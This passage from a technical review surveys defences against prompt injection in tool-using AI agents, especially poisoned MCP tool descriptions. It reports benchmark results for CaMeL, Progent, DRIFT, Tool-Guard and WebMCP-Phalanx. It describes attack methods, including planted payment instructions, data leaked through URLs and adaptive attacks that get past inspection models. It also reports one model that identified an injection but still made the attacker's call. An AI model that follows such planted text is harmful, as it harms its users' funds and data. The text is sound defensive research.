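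### Measuring the privilege a defence leaves open

An attack success rate covers only calls that the agent tried to make. If the model ignores the planted text, the test counts as a success for the defence, even if the defence would have allowed the harmful call. Sharma and colleagues had this problem with one of AgentDojo's standard attacks, which never succeeded against their unprotected agent.

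Their tool, Ajar, instead asks a defence about calls that the agent has not made. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent. The notice raises the rent by 100, so the agent has to change a standing order from 1,100 to 1,200. Ajar replays the correct steps and, at each point, asks whether the defence would allow various other calls, such as changing a different standing order or setting the rent to 0.01. It then calculates

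leakage = Σ w(c) a(c) / Σ w(c)

The sums cover calls that the task does not need, and a(c) is 1 if the defence allows call c and 0 otherwise. The weight w(c) is 1, 3, 9 or 27, depending on whether anyone can undo the call and whether it affects other people or money. A defence could reach zero leakage by refusing every call, so Ajar also measures how many of the necessary calls the defence allows.

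Sharma and colleagues tested five defences on all 97 AgentDojo tasks. Two were CaMeL and Progent. In the third, Permission Assistant, a model predicts whether the user would permit each call. In the fourth, AC4A, a model writes access rules once for each task. The fifth was the Auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which a classifier blocks calls that look irreversible, destructive or outside the environment the user has declared. The table gives the results in per cent, with Claude Sonnet 5 making the decisions or writing the rules.

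| Defence | Leakage | Necessary calls allowed | Tasks completed, without → with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1 | 96.1 | 85.6 → 74.2 |
| CaMeL | 9.0 | 70.0 | 86.6 → 64.9 |
| Progent | 10.3 | 90.2 | 87.6 → 87.6 |
| AC4A | 11.1 | 71.5 | 85.6 → 50.5 |
| Claude Code Auto mode | 30.1 | – | 92.4 → 89.0 |

For comparison, a list of permitted tool names with no limits on arguments leaked 35.5%. Rules written from the benchmark's answers leaked 0.2% and still allowed 91% of the necessary calls, so the defences allowed far more than the tasks required.

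Progent and AC4A had almost the same leakage, but the agent completed 37 percentage points more tasks with Progent, so a strict defence does not always greatly reduce task completion. In the rent task, Progent allowed the correct amount but also allowed 0.01, while CaMeL refused both. Only Permission Assistant allowed the correct amount and refused all three wrong amounts in that comparison, although Auto mode also decided correctly on every amount it was tested with.

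The differences among the first four defences are too small to rank them. Auto mode's leakage is clearly higher, but Ajar could score it only on the calls its agent proposed. AgentDojo's checks confirmed only 27% of Ajar's labels for which calls a task needs, and the rest depend on the researchers' rules. Leakage also doesn't measure successful attacks. CaMeL would have allowed the calls behind 16 of the benchmark's 609 attacks, but an agent would still have had to follow the planted text and propose them.

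### Guarantees against flexibility

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue most strongly for guarantees. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to be reliably safe with current models, and recommend building agents that can do less. Willison makes a similar argument for CaMeL. He argues that a detector that catches 99% of attacks fails as a security measure, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. A rule enforced by ordinary code doesn't have this weakness, because it applies no matter how persuasive the planted text is.

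Li, Liu and colleagues reply that nobody can write the right rules in advance, because an agent discovers much of what it has to do during the task, so fixed rules will either miss attacks or block useful work. Ajar's results give this argument some support. When Sharma and colleagues stopped Progent from updating its rules, its leakage rose from 10.3% to 16.1%, while the share of necessary calls it allowed hardly changed. But Progent's updates can also go wrong. In 16 cases, it allowed a legitimate call at one point in a task and refused it at another point where the call was equally valid.

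Flexible systems have to trust a model with more decisions. Shi, He and colleagues object that DRIFT relies on a model's judgement with no deterministic check behind it. DRIFT also treats reading as harmless, but Willison pointed out in 2023 that an agent can leak private data just by requesting a web page, because the data can be part of the address. ToolFence is stricter and skips the review only for local reads whose arguments come from the user.

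The stricter systems also depend on models, because a model usually writes the rules or the program. The five defences repeated only 91–98% of their decisions when Sharma and colleagues gave them identical inputs a second time. Planted text cannot make the agent break the rules if they are right, but the rules may be wrong.

Limits on tool calls also do not stop an injection from changing what the agent tells its user. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a planted instruction leads the quarantined model to return an empty summary of the user's emails, and FIDES passes the summary on without breaking any rule. Progent does not cover attacks on the agent's text. DRIFT tries to remove planted instructions but cannot guarantee that it will find them.

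How much flexibility an agent needs depends on its job. A company that pays the same suppliers every month can fix the steps in advance and check account numbers against its records, so strict rules would interfere little with the work. A personal assistant that acts on whatever arrives in an inbox would be much less useful under the same rules. It is more practical to let such an agent read and draft fairly freely, but require approval for payments, deletions and messages to strangers. Approval requests would have to be rare enough for the user to keep reading them.

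## Whether those limits hold when the description is poisoned

The systems in the previous section keep tool outputs away from the model that plans the work or writes the rules. But that model still needs to know which tools exist and what arguments they take, for example to plan an invoice payment. In MCP, the tool's supplier provides this information. If the weather tool's description contains an instruction to make an extra payment, the planner may put that payment in the plan before the agent has opened any files. The software that checks later calls against the plan would then let the payment through.

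### What the planners and policy writers read

A model writes Progent's rules after reading the user's request and the definitions of the available tools. Shi, He and colleagues state that this model "sees only trusted content at this stage". Their threat model lets an attacker control anything a tool returns, but not the user's request, the model or its system prompt. The statement is true if the developer wrote the tool definitions, but not if one came from a hostile server. The model also rereads the definitions each time it updates the rules.

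Li, Liu and colleagues make a similar assumption for DRIFT. They describe the planning stage as free of injection risk because the agent has not yet interacted with its environment. That rules out injection through tool outputs, but not through tool descriptions. A poisoned description can also affect DRIFT later, because a model relies on the tool's description to judge whether an unplanned call only reads data and can therefore go ahead. The component that removes planted instructions examines only what tools return, not their descriptions.

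CaMeL's privileged model writes a program that calls the tools, so it needs at least their names and parameters. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents and their defences, CaMeL assumes that the user's request is trustworthy and the security policies are correct. Lee and colleagues add that CaMeL and the Dual LLM pattern both assume that untrusted content has already been identified. If the system treats a supplier's tool description as trusted, the privileged model could write the attacker's payment into the program, and the interpreter would presumably treat it as part of the user's task. A policy of asking the user about every new account would still catch the payment. FIDES explicitly labels tool descriptions as trusted.

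Progent's solver does not prevent this, because it checks only whether later changes expand what the rules allow. If a poisoned description leads the model to allow a payment to the attacker in the first set of rules, the solver will not flag it. Progent can ask a person to review the first rules, and a careful reviewer could remove that permission.

The first stage also provides most of the protection in both systems, so an attacker who can influence the planner or the policy writer has reached the main part of the defence. In tests on tool outputs, Progent's first rules alone cut the attack success rate to 2.5%, compared with 1.0% for the full system. DRIFT's planner alone cut it to 2.1%, compared with 1.4% for the full system.

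### Five defences tested on poisoned descriptions

In their ICML 2026 paper on cross-tool poisoning, Shi, Wang and colleagues tested how well defences built for tool outputs work against poisoned tool descriptions. They used GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 76 tools. The attacker's goal was to send money, forward emails, post messages to a leak channel or reserve a hotel, depending on the suite. They poisoned the descriptions of the roughly 40% of tools that agents use least. They also adapted the poisoned text to mislead the models that write the policies in Progent and DRIFT.

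Two of the five defences only change the prompt. One tells the model to ignore possible injections, and the other repeats the user's request after each tool call. A third, tool filtering, removes tools that look irrelevant to the task. The table gives the results in per cent, with a separate undefended baseline for each defence.

| Defence | Attack success, without → with defence | Tasks completed with no attack, without → with defence |
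|---|---|---|
| Warning in the system prompt | 42.3 → 19.6 | 80.4 → 76.3 |
| Repeating the request | 39.2 → 43.3 | 76.3 → 85.6 |
| Tool filtering | 42.3 → 10.3 | 78.4 → 69.1 |
| DRIFT | 20.6 → 24.7 | 76.3 → 68.0 |
| Progent | 32.0 → 19.6 | 73.2 → 43.3 |

DRIFT gave no measurable protection. The apparent increase is only four tasks out of 97, which could easily be chance. Progent stopped fewer than half of the attacks. On the same model and benchmark, when the attacks came through tool outputs, DRIFT cut the success rate from 51.7% to 1.7% and Progent cut it from 39.9% to 1.0%. Those attacks had different goals and wording, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

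Tool filtering did best, probably because it removes a tool's description from the context along with the tool. The experiment favored filtering because most of the poisoned tools were not needed for the tasks. A filter would have to keep a poisoned file-reading tool if the task were to read an invoice.

The exact figures for Progent warrant some caution. Its large loss of utility when there was no attack did not appear in the earlier tests, so something about this set-up evidently suited it badly. Most attackers also could not poison 40% of the tools unless one hostile server supplied much of the toolset.

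### CaMeL and trained models on MCPTox

CaMeL was not among the five, but Li, Cao and Xiao tested it in their evaluation of ToolFence, using 150 cases from MCPTox, the benchmark for poisoned descriptions. They also tested two models trained with StruQ and SecAlign to resist injection. The table compares attack success rates, in per cent, on MCPTox and on AgentDojo, where the attacks come through tool outputs.

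| Model | Defence | Outputs (AgentDojo) | Descriptions (MCPTox) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-max | None | 21.2 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3-max | PromptArmor | 0.8 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3-max | CaMeL | 0.0 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3-max | ToolFence | 0.0 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 15.5 | 42.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | StruQ | 3.4 | 35.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | SecAlign | 1.5 | 30.3 |

CaMeL stopped every attack through tool outputs but only about two thirds of those through tool descriptions. Its structure still helps against poisoned descriptions, perhaps because its policies check a call's arguments regardless of why the model proposed the call. The defenses that rely on training, SecAlign and StruQ, helped much less. SecAlign stopped about 90% of attacks through outputs but only 28% of those through descriptions, and StruQ stopped 78% and 17%. These drops are to be expected, since neither method's training examples contain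 poisoned descriptions. The two benchmarks also differ in their tasks and in the attacker's goals, so the differences in results can't be attributed to the channel alone.

ToolFence did better than CaMeL on descriptions. This may be because the agent reads a catalogue that can contain suppliers' own descriptions, but the model that grants permissions reads a separate, reviewed list of tools. A poisoned description can still lead the agent to propose a payment, but it can't create the permission for one. 6.1% of the attacks still succeeded, possibly because the reviewing model can add permissions during the task. The approach also depends on somebody reviewing each tool, which is practical for a company with a few dozen tools but not for an agent that encounters new ones on every website.

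### Planning without the supplier's text

*ACE* (2025) proposes an architecture in which the system first writes an abstract plan using only trusted information, then matches each step to an installed app. For the invoice, the abstract plan might be to read a file, extract an account number and an amount, and make one payment. A weather app's description can't add a second payment because the system doesn't use it when writing the abstract plan. Matching steps to apps still requires some information about what each app does, so a supplier who exaggerates might be assigned a step that should have gone to a better app.

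A developer could also treat descriptions as untrusted from the start. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* does this in a formal model, where the agent reads the descriptions before anything else. In one example, a malicious server's description contains an instruction to redirect Alice's email to the attacker through a trusted mail server. Withdrawing the malicious server's tools after the agent reads the description does not stop the attack, because the agent sends the email with the trusted server's tool. A stricter rule blocks the redirected email by withdrawing every tool except Alice's own send tool, whose recipient is fixed. But the agent reads the descriptions when the session begins, so the rule applies from then on, and the agent could do little besides send email to that recipient.

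*VIGIL* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier flexible defences for implicitly assuming that tools are reliable. Its system derives constraints from the user's request alone. A model then rewrites tool descriptions and outputs as neutral statements, removing commands and false urgency, before the planner reads them. The planner considers several courses of action, and a verifier rejects any that break the constraints or that the request does not require.

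The VIGIL paper extended AgentDojo to 496 tools and tested its defense against 959 attacks, with 537 in tool definitions and 422 in return values or error messages. VIGIL reduced the average attack success rate to about 8–12% with Qwen3-max and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents with fixed plans usually completed fewer than 12% of their tasks under these attacks, and VIGIL more than doubled that share. But VIGIL's rewriting model has to read the poisoned text, so it could be misled too. Unlike TRUSTDESC, which writes new descriptions from the code, it also works from the supplier's own words, so a false statement about what a tool does could survive in neutral language.

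*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (November 2026) covers checking the arguments of each call but explicitly excludes attacks on tool selection. Such a check might still stop an extra payment, because the user never authorised the attacker's account number, but it would not stop a supplier from winning the agent's business with a false description.

### Tool-Guard: planning for two groups of tools

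Shi, Wang and colleagues designed Tool-Guard to defend against cross-tool poisoning. It looks for tools that the agent seems to be misusing, rather than for the poisoned description, and lets the planner consider those tools without reading the other descriptions.

Tool-Guard divides the tools into an "influenced" group and a group for all the others. It splits D, the set of all tool descriptions, into D₁ for the influenced tools and D₂ for the rest, and asks the planner for two candidate actions:

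aₜ ∼ π(mₜ, D₁)

bₜ ∼ π(mₜ, D₂)

The planner can also answer that no tool in a group is suitable. If only one group produces a tool call, Tool-Guard considers that call. If both do, it picks one by a fixed rule or at random. The influenced group holds the suspected targets of an attack, which are usually honest tools.

1. The influenced group starts empty, so the planner reads all three descriptions together. The weather tool's description leads it to propose an extra payment.
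2. Two checks examine the proposed call before it runs. The account number appears neither in the user's request nor in any tool output, so the call fails.
3. Tool-Guard moves the payment tool into the influenced group, and the planner tries again with each group separately.
4. With only the payment tool in view, the planner has no invoice details and finds nothing suitable to do. With the other two tools, it proposes reading the invoice.
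5. Once the agent has read the invoice, the planner considers the payment tool without seeing the weather tool's description, and proposes the payment that the user wanted.

Tool-Guard allows at most three attempts at the same call. It can also group whole MCP servers instead of single tools, so that one server's descriptions can't influence the use of another's tools.

The alignment check tests whether the tool suits the task. According to the published template, its input is the user's request, the steps already approved, and the tool's name and description, but not the arguments. The suspicion check tests whether the arguments have a known source. Its input is the request, the approved steps, earlier tool outputs, and the tool's name and arguments, but no tool descriptions.

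Shi, Wang and colleagues attribute much of Tool-Guard's strength to keeping poisoned descriptions out of both checks. The suspicion check does keep them out. The alignment check reads one description, although in a cross-tool attack it normally belongs to an honest tool, such as the payment tool. The suspicion check accepts any account number that appears in an earlier output, so it would accept one from a forged invoice. Tool-Guard therefore protects against poisoned descriptions but needs another defence alongside it for poisoned outputs.

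The published planning template also differs from the design. It puts both groups of tools into one prompt, with an instruction to choose from only one group. If the experiments used this template, the planner could still read the weather tool's description while considering a payment, and the separation depended on the model following that instruction.

### How well Tool-Guard worked

On GPT-4o-mini, Tool-Guard cut the attack success rate from 10.31% to 0% in one run. Over five runs, the rate with Tool-Guard averaged 0.82%. The table shows the rates for the other four models, in per cent.

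| Model | Attack success, without → with Tool-Guard | Tasks completed with no attack, without → with | Tasks completed under attack, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.3 → 2.1 | 76.3 → 72.2 | 54.6 → 58.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.6 → 0.0 | 60.8 → 62.9 | 27.8 → 37.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.0 → 1.0 | 69.1 → 78.4 | 57.7 → 50.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4.1 → 1.0 | 69.1 → 69.1 | 72.2 → 67.0 |

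These are large reductions on GPT-4o and the two Gemini models, and Tool-Guard reduced utility only slightly when there was no attack. An attacker could still stop the agent from working. In the Slack suite, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed none of its tasks under attack, with or without Tool-Guard, although Tool-Guard blocked every attempt to post the messages.

Shi, Wang and colleagues also tried five adaptive attacks, which used poisoned descriptions designed to get past the two checks. The strongest, which used an automated search, succeeded in 15.45% of cases without Tool-Guard and 2.06% with it. None of the other four succeeded against Tool-Guard.

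This evidence is weaker than it looks because the adaptive tests all used GPT-4o-mini, which seldom followed poisoned descriptions. Even without a defence, the strongest attack succeeded on only 15 of 97 tasks, so the tests could show little about a more susceptible model. GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash would have been a harder test. All five models are well behind the current frontier, and newer ones might respond differently as planners and as checkers.

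Tool-Guard used about 1.45 times as many tokens as the undefended agent and took about 3.7 times as long. Progent took 1.2 times as long, and DRIFT took 7.3 times as long. The extra time would matter little when an agent is paying an invoice but could be annoying in a conversation.

Removing parts of Tool-Guard shows what the grouping contributes. One variant kept the two checks but had no groups. Another hid the suspected tools from the planner instead of considering them separately. The table gives the results for GPT-4o, in per cent.

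| Version | Attack success | Tasks completed with no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Tool-Guard | 2.1 | 72.2 | 58.8 |
| Checks only | 2.1 | 55.7 | 26.8 |
| Checks, with suspected tools hidden | 3.1 | 62.9 | 41.2 |

Nearly all of the protection against attacks came from the checks. Grouping let the agent carry on with its task after a check rejected a call, which more than doubled the share of tasks it completed under attack. The security depends mainly on two judgements by a language model, rather than on the isolated planning that the paper's title emphasises. Those judgements can fail when an honest task resembles the attacker's goal. With GPT-4o, one failed task was to summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague, in a suite where the attacker wanted messages posted to a leak channel.

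### WebMCP-Phalanx: one defence for both channels

Lee and colleagues' WebMCP-Phalanx, from August 2026, covers both tool descriptions and outputs. It is designed for WebMCP, where a compromised advertising script can register tools on a legitimate site. The browser labels each tool according to who registered it and how it behaves. A quarantined model without tools then inspects descriptions and outputs, and a privileged model receives only what passes. This differs from Willison's Dual LLM pattern, in which the privileged model never reads untrusted text.

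The experiment covered four levels of protection, with 80 runs for each level and channel. An attack counted as successful if the agent called the malicious tool and the attacker received the data.

| Level | Protection | Successful attacks through descriptions | Successful attacks through outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | 69 of 80 | 42 of 80 |
| L1 | Labels | 71 of 80 | 38 of 80 |
| L2 | Labels, with suspect text stripped out by fixed rules | 25 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
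| L3 | Labels, with a quarantined model inspecting the text | 0 of 80 | 2 of 80 |

Labels made almost no difference against poisoned tool outputs or poisoned descriptions. The browser assigns a label when a script registers a tool, before the tool has returned anything, so the label can't reflect what a later output will contain. A poisoned description does exist at that point, but the browser gives valid credentials to every script on the page that registers a tool, so the advertising script's tool looks as legitimate as the shop's own. However, the credentials always stopped a script from removing or replacing another script's tools, which it could do in all 20 runs without them.

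Stripping worked well on outputs because the software can replace the whole output, including any planted text, with a placeholder. This also removes data the agent may need, such as the account number on an invoice it has to pay. Stripping a description leaves the tool's name, which the agent needs to call the tool and which can still influence it. Lee and colleagues kept the planted text the same and varied only the name. With stripping, no attacks succeeded when the name was unrelated to the task, but 70% did when it sounded like an essential step.

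The quarantined model stopped the attacks through tool descriptions at every degree of relevance, presumably because it could read the instructions in a description and reject the tool. Two attacks through tool outputs still succeeded. In both, the name of the data-stealing tool led the agent to call it before, or in the same turn as, the tool whose output carried the planted instruction, so the quarantined model had no output to inspect yet.

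The defence did not noticeably reduce utility. In the tests on descriptions, agents completed 56 of 80 tasks with the full defence and 61 of 80 with neither an attack nor a defence, a difference well within chance. Undefended agents under attack completed 66, because in one scenario the malicious tool's name helped the agent complete more of the steps. Using the attacked agents as the baseline would therefore overstate how much the defence reduced utility.

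A tool's output can also stay in the conversation after the tool is removed. In another test, a tool on one page returned an instruction to make a bank transfer, and the agent then moved to a second page. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 80% of runs. Removing the first page's tools lowered this only to 70%, because the instruction remained. When the system also stopped treating the old output as trusted, no attack succeeded.

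The perfect score on descriptions did not hold under an adaptive attack. Lee and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew the quarantined model's prompt and could see whether each attempt worked. This attacker got 15 of 16 descriptions past the inspection, usually after a single rewrite, by relying on the tool's name instead of the text the model was inspecting. Lee and colleagues propose that the browser block all calls until the system has validated every part of a tool's metadata, including its name, but they have not tested this.

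## Where resistance comes from in current systems

Most of the defences described so far are research prototypes, so agents in everyday use have to rely on their ordinary parts. Four of these parts handle an instruction planted in the weather tool's description. MCP defines the message that delivers the description, a framework copies the description into the model's context, the model follows or ignores the instruction, and the client runs or blocks any resulting payment. Any of the four could help to stop the attack. At present, most of the resistance usually comes from the model, and some models resist far better than others.

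### The cross-framework study

Shaikh and Montaruli ran the same models through different frameworks to find out which layer resists poisoned tools. Their study, presented in November 2026, combined 18 models, 12 frameworks and 45 attack scenarios. One of the 12 "frameworks" is OpenAI's API used directly, which provides a baseline without a framework.

In each run, the user gave the agent a harmless task. The agent had access to a malicious server and to a legitimate one with five tools for handling files and making web requests. The researchers planted a secret in a folder the agent could read and logged every request that reached the attacker's address.

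This design gives 9,720 combinations. Of these, 268 did not run, mostly because four frameworks could not use GPT-5.5, and 237 ended in errors. The attacks succeeded in 2,113 of the remaining 9,215, or 22.9%. Including the errors would change this rate only slightly, to 22.4% if they all counted as failed attacks or 24.9% if they all counted as successful ones.

A success did not always mean that the attacker got the secret.

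| Strongest evidence of success | Combinations | Share of successes | Share of all valid combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The secret reached the attacker's address | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| A request reached the address without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| The agent made a call the attacker wanted, but nothing reached the address | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |

The 2.8% figure for verified theft probably understates the danger. In 1,067 of the 1,371 cases in the last row, the agent called a tool on the malicious server, and the researchers' version of that server only recorded the call. A real attacker would have received whatever the call contained, although some calls may have contained nothing valuable. In another 290 cases, the agent read a secret file without sending anything.

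The measurements look reliable. The researchers checked 1,259 transcripts by hand, and when they repeated the whole experiment, 93.5% of the combinations gave the same result.

The paper groups its results by type of attack, which allows only a rough comparison of entry points. The 26 scenarios that targeted tool descriptions succeeded 27.2% of the time, and a group of "confused deputy" scenarios, which planted text outside the descriptions, succeeded 25.7% of the time. Attacks through annotations succeeded 24.3% of the time. Attacks on how the agent fills in a tool's parameters had the highest rate, 51.9%, but that figure seems to rest on a single scenario. Four other scenarios are named after channels such as notifications, but they used descriptions that only mentioned those channels, so their rates do not measure attacks through the channels.

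### Frameworks pass the text on

The choice of framework made little difference on average.

| Framework | Attack success | Likely reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| AG2 | 4.6% | Rarely completes the outgoing calls that the attacks need |
| Pydantic AI | 16.6% | Rejects a tool whose name is already in use |
| Eight other frameworks | 23.4–26.1% | – |
| OpenAI's API with no framework | 25.3% | – |
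| smolagents | 34.4% | Presents tools to the model as Python code |

The eight frameworks in the middle were no safer on average than using no framework. Shaikh and Montaruli also read the source code and found that none of the frameworks deliberately checks tool descriptions. None looks for text that resembles an instruction, limits a description's length or compares it with an earlier version.

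Two frameworks blocked some attacks by accident. In 14 of the scenarios, the malicious server reused the name of a legitimate tool, and Pydantic AI refused to load the duplicate. This stopped 250 combinations before they reached the model. Excluding those combinations, Pydantic AI's attack success rate would be 25.0%, in line with the rest. With AG2, the model still produced the malicious calls, but the software that runs the calls seldom completed them. That software might also fail to complete legitimate calls, but the study did not test this.

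Individual models varied more between frameworks than the averages show. Across the eight frameworks and the plain API, a typical model's highest and lowest rates were 10.2 percentage points apart, and Llama 4 Maverick's were 36.5 points apart. A developer who has already chosen a model could therefore benefit from testing it in several frameworks.

The researchers built a simple scanner to see what a framework could do by checking descriptions when a tool is first loaded. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and flagged 9 of 125 benign descriptions, a false alarm rate of 7.2%. Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that legitimately referred to another tool on the same server. The scenarios it missed either planted text outside the description or used wording that its patterns did not cover. A check for descriptions longer than 500 characters caught nothing that the other checks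 missed.

The scanner is weak protection by itself, but it adds little work, since a company with 50 tools would have to check only three or four false alarms when it set them up. The test also used known attacks, so the scanner would probably do worse against an attacker who had read its rules.

### Differences between models

The choice of model mattered far more. The table shows a selection of the 18.

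| Model | Successful attacks | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 of 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 of 527 | 1.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22 of 534 | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 of 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 of 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 114 of 527 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 of 533 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 of 493 | 49.7% |

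Anthropic's newer models resisted prompt injection much better than its older ones, but Mistral Large 3 did worse than its predecessor. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most plausible explanation is how much each developer invests in training its models to resist.

A low rate can have other causes, though. The study did not measure how often agents completed their tasks when there was no attack. An older model such as Gemma 3 27B may have scored well partly because it struggled to carry out the attacker's steps, a problem AgentDojo also reports with weak models.

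Claude Fable 5's result may owe a lot to the provider's content filter. With the CrewAI framework, 43 of the model's 45 runs ended in errors, as did 25 runs with Pydantic AI. The paper attributes these errors to the filter, which refused the requests before the model produced any output. The study left these runs out of the attack success rate, but the filter probably acted on many requests from the other frameworks too, and the study may have counted those refusals as resistance by the model. People who use the model through the same provider get the protection either way, but it might not carry over to a provider with a different filter.

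Claude Opus 4.8's refusals are clearer evidence that a model can recognise these attacks. It explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description as the reason. Claude Sonnet 5 was less consistent. In 4 of its 10 failures, it identified the text as a prompt injection but still made the attacker's call. To stop these attacks, a system that watches the model's messages for warnings would have had to block the call as well as report the warning.

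Every model faced the same fixed attacks, which came from published techniques. A model may have seen similar examples in training, and nobody adapted the attacks to the most resistant models. The low attack success rates therefore show good resistance to known attacks, but not necessarily to an attacker who had refined attacks by testing them on those models.

Resistance also depends on what the attacker asks for. *Nothing Breaks*, the September 2026 study of attacks that weaken security settings, found that Claude Sonnet 5 never removed a newer form of encryption from a server's settings in 30 undefended runs. In a second test, a Claude model from the same line weakened a check on software signatures in all 20 runs. Changing a configuration file can look like routine maintenance, so it is less obviously wrong than sending a secret to an unknown address. A model's results on data theft may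 therefore be a poor predictor of how it handles quieter attacks.

### What developers report about tool outputs

Model developers publish their own test results in documents called system cards. These results mostly cover text from outside the agent, such as web pages and files. Several of the tests give the attacker many attempts, unlike the cross-framework study.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic reported that no attack succeeded against browser agents running Claude Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 2.6% against Claude Mythos 5, 2.8% against Fable 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

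Coding agents were even more resistant. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports that adaptive attacks had a success rate of 0.41% against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts at each scenario.

These are large improvements, but attack success rates can vary widely by setting. VentureBeat compared Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, across settings. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. The model is out of date, but its results show why developers should look for figures that match their own kind of agent.

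The choice of headline can also make a model look more resistant than it is. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that Anthropic disclosed this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. The headline and the reported decline could both be accurate, since a model can improve on one benchmark and get worse on another.

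None of the published rates above separately measures attacks through tool descriptions. GPT-5.4 ignored planted instructions in tool outputs but followed them in descriptions, so a good result on web pages doesn't show that a model will resist poisoned descriptions. The cross-framework study suggests that Anthropic's latest models also resist attacks in descriptions well. It tested only one of OpenAI's recent flagship models, GPT-5.5, which followed about one in eight of the attacks.

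### What the client adds

A framework is a library, while a client such as Claude Desktop or Cursor is part of a finished application with its own system prompt, settings and approval boxes. Huang and colleagues' comparison of seven clients, described earlier, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all of them except Gemini CLI, yet the attacks were far more successful against Cursor than against the others.

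They conclude that the client matters more than the model. The experiment shows that the client can matter a great deal even when the model stays the same, but it does not establish that the client matters more, because it did not compare several models within each client. The earlier experiment with identical tool definitions in Claude Code and OpenCode also suggests that the client can have a large effect.

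This is compatible with the small differences between frameworks. Shaikh and Montaruli gave every model the same system prompt and used simple test programs with no user to approve or reject calls. Their design isolated the effect of the framework but removed most of the differences between finished applications. A cautious system prompt or a well-designed approval box could make the same model considerably safer.

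The approval box is useful only if users still read it and it shows them what matters. In the invoice example, the client could approve weather forecasts automatically and request approval only for payments. It could show the recipient and the amount in full, because the user can check those details.

### The server's instructions field

A client also decides which parts of a server's text reach the model, including the general instructions that a server can supply alongside its tool descriptions. According to the project's November 2025 guidance, a client may put these instructions in the system prompt, and their exact use depends on the application (Model Context Protocol (2025)). The guidance therefore advises server developers to write them carefully. This is good advice for honest developers, but it does not stop a dishonest one from supplying malicious instructions.

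The client can determine whether an attack succeeds. In the *Nothing Breaks* experiment described earlier, text planted in the server instructions field always worked when the client passed it to the model and never worked when it did not. *Nothing Breaks* also examined the code and documentation of three popular clients, Goose, OpenAI's Codex CLI and LibreChat, and found that all three place server instructions in a trusted part of the prompt. Goose's maintainers already remove one type of hidden text from the field, so they evidently regard it as a possible route for attacks. The study did not test the attack on these three products, and their models or other safeguards might have stopped it.

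Leaving out the server instructions field is an unusually easy defence, because many agents can work without it. Tool descriptions are harder to remove, since the model needs them to choose a tool. A client that uses server instructions could show them to the user first, or accept them only from servers the organisation has reviewed.

### What MCP requires

The MCP specification requires clients to treat tool annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The rule appears in both the November 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025) and the revision of 28 July 2026.

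The rule covers annotations, such as the read-only label, but does not mention the ordinary description that the model reads. The specification's overview is broader, advising distrust of "descriptions of tool behavior such as annotations" unless they come from a trusted server (Model Context Protocol). This could include the main description, but the advice is not formally binding because the overview uses a lower-case "should".

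The July specification requires servers to "sanitize" tool outputs and recommends that clients validate the results before passing them to the model (Model Context Protocol). It does not explain how to make text safe for a language model. A server can also define a schema for its results, such as a number for the temperature and a string for the weather conditions, and clients should check results against it. This check would reject a sentence in the temperature field but accept a planted instruction in the conditions field, because an instruction is also a string.

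The same page recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. It also recommends that clients ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, show the user what the agent is about to send, and keep a log. The overview states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and leaves them to the developers of each application.

The specification also doesn't give clients a reliable way to decide which servers to trust. Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) warns that the protocol does not verify the name and version a server reports for itself, and that clients should not use them for security decisions. An organisation has to establish trust by other means, such as its own list of approved servers.

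The July revision removed sessions, added rules for caching and tightened checks on login credentials (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). These changes can help a client connect to the right server with the right credentials, but *Key Changes* lists no change to how clients should treat tool descriptions or outputs.

Two of the changes still affect metadata. A server may no longer show different tools to different connections, although it may vary the list over time or according to the user's permissions. This should make descriptions easier to compare and audit, but a malicious server could ignore the rule. The revision also moves the instructions field into the reply to a new "server/discover" request. Clients do not have to send this request, and those that never do should never receive the instructions.

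In March 2026, the project's maintainers discussed proposals to add labels to the protocol that would show whether a tool reads private data, exposes the agent to untrusted content or can send data out (Model Context Protocol). A client could then intervene when one session combined all three. The July changes do not include these labels. The server would supply them, so a client would need to check them or trust whoever wrote them.

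### Who should enforce the boundary

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations. All five were rejected.

| Recipient | Subject of the report | Reason for rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| MCP software kit | Descriptions that change after approval | The application should review tool calls |
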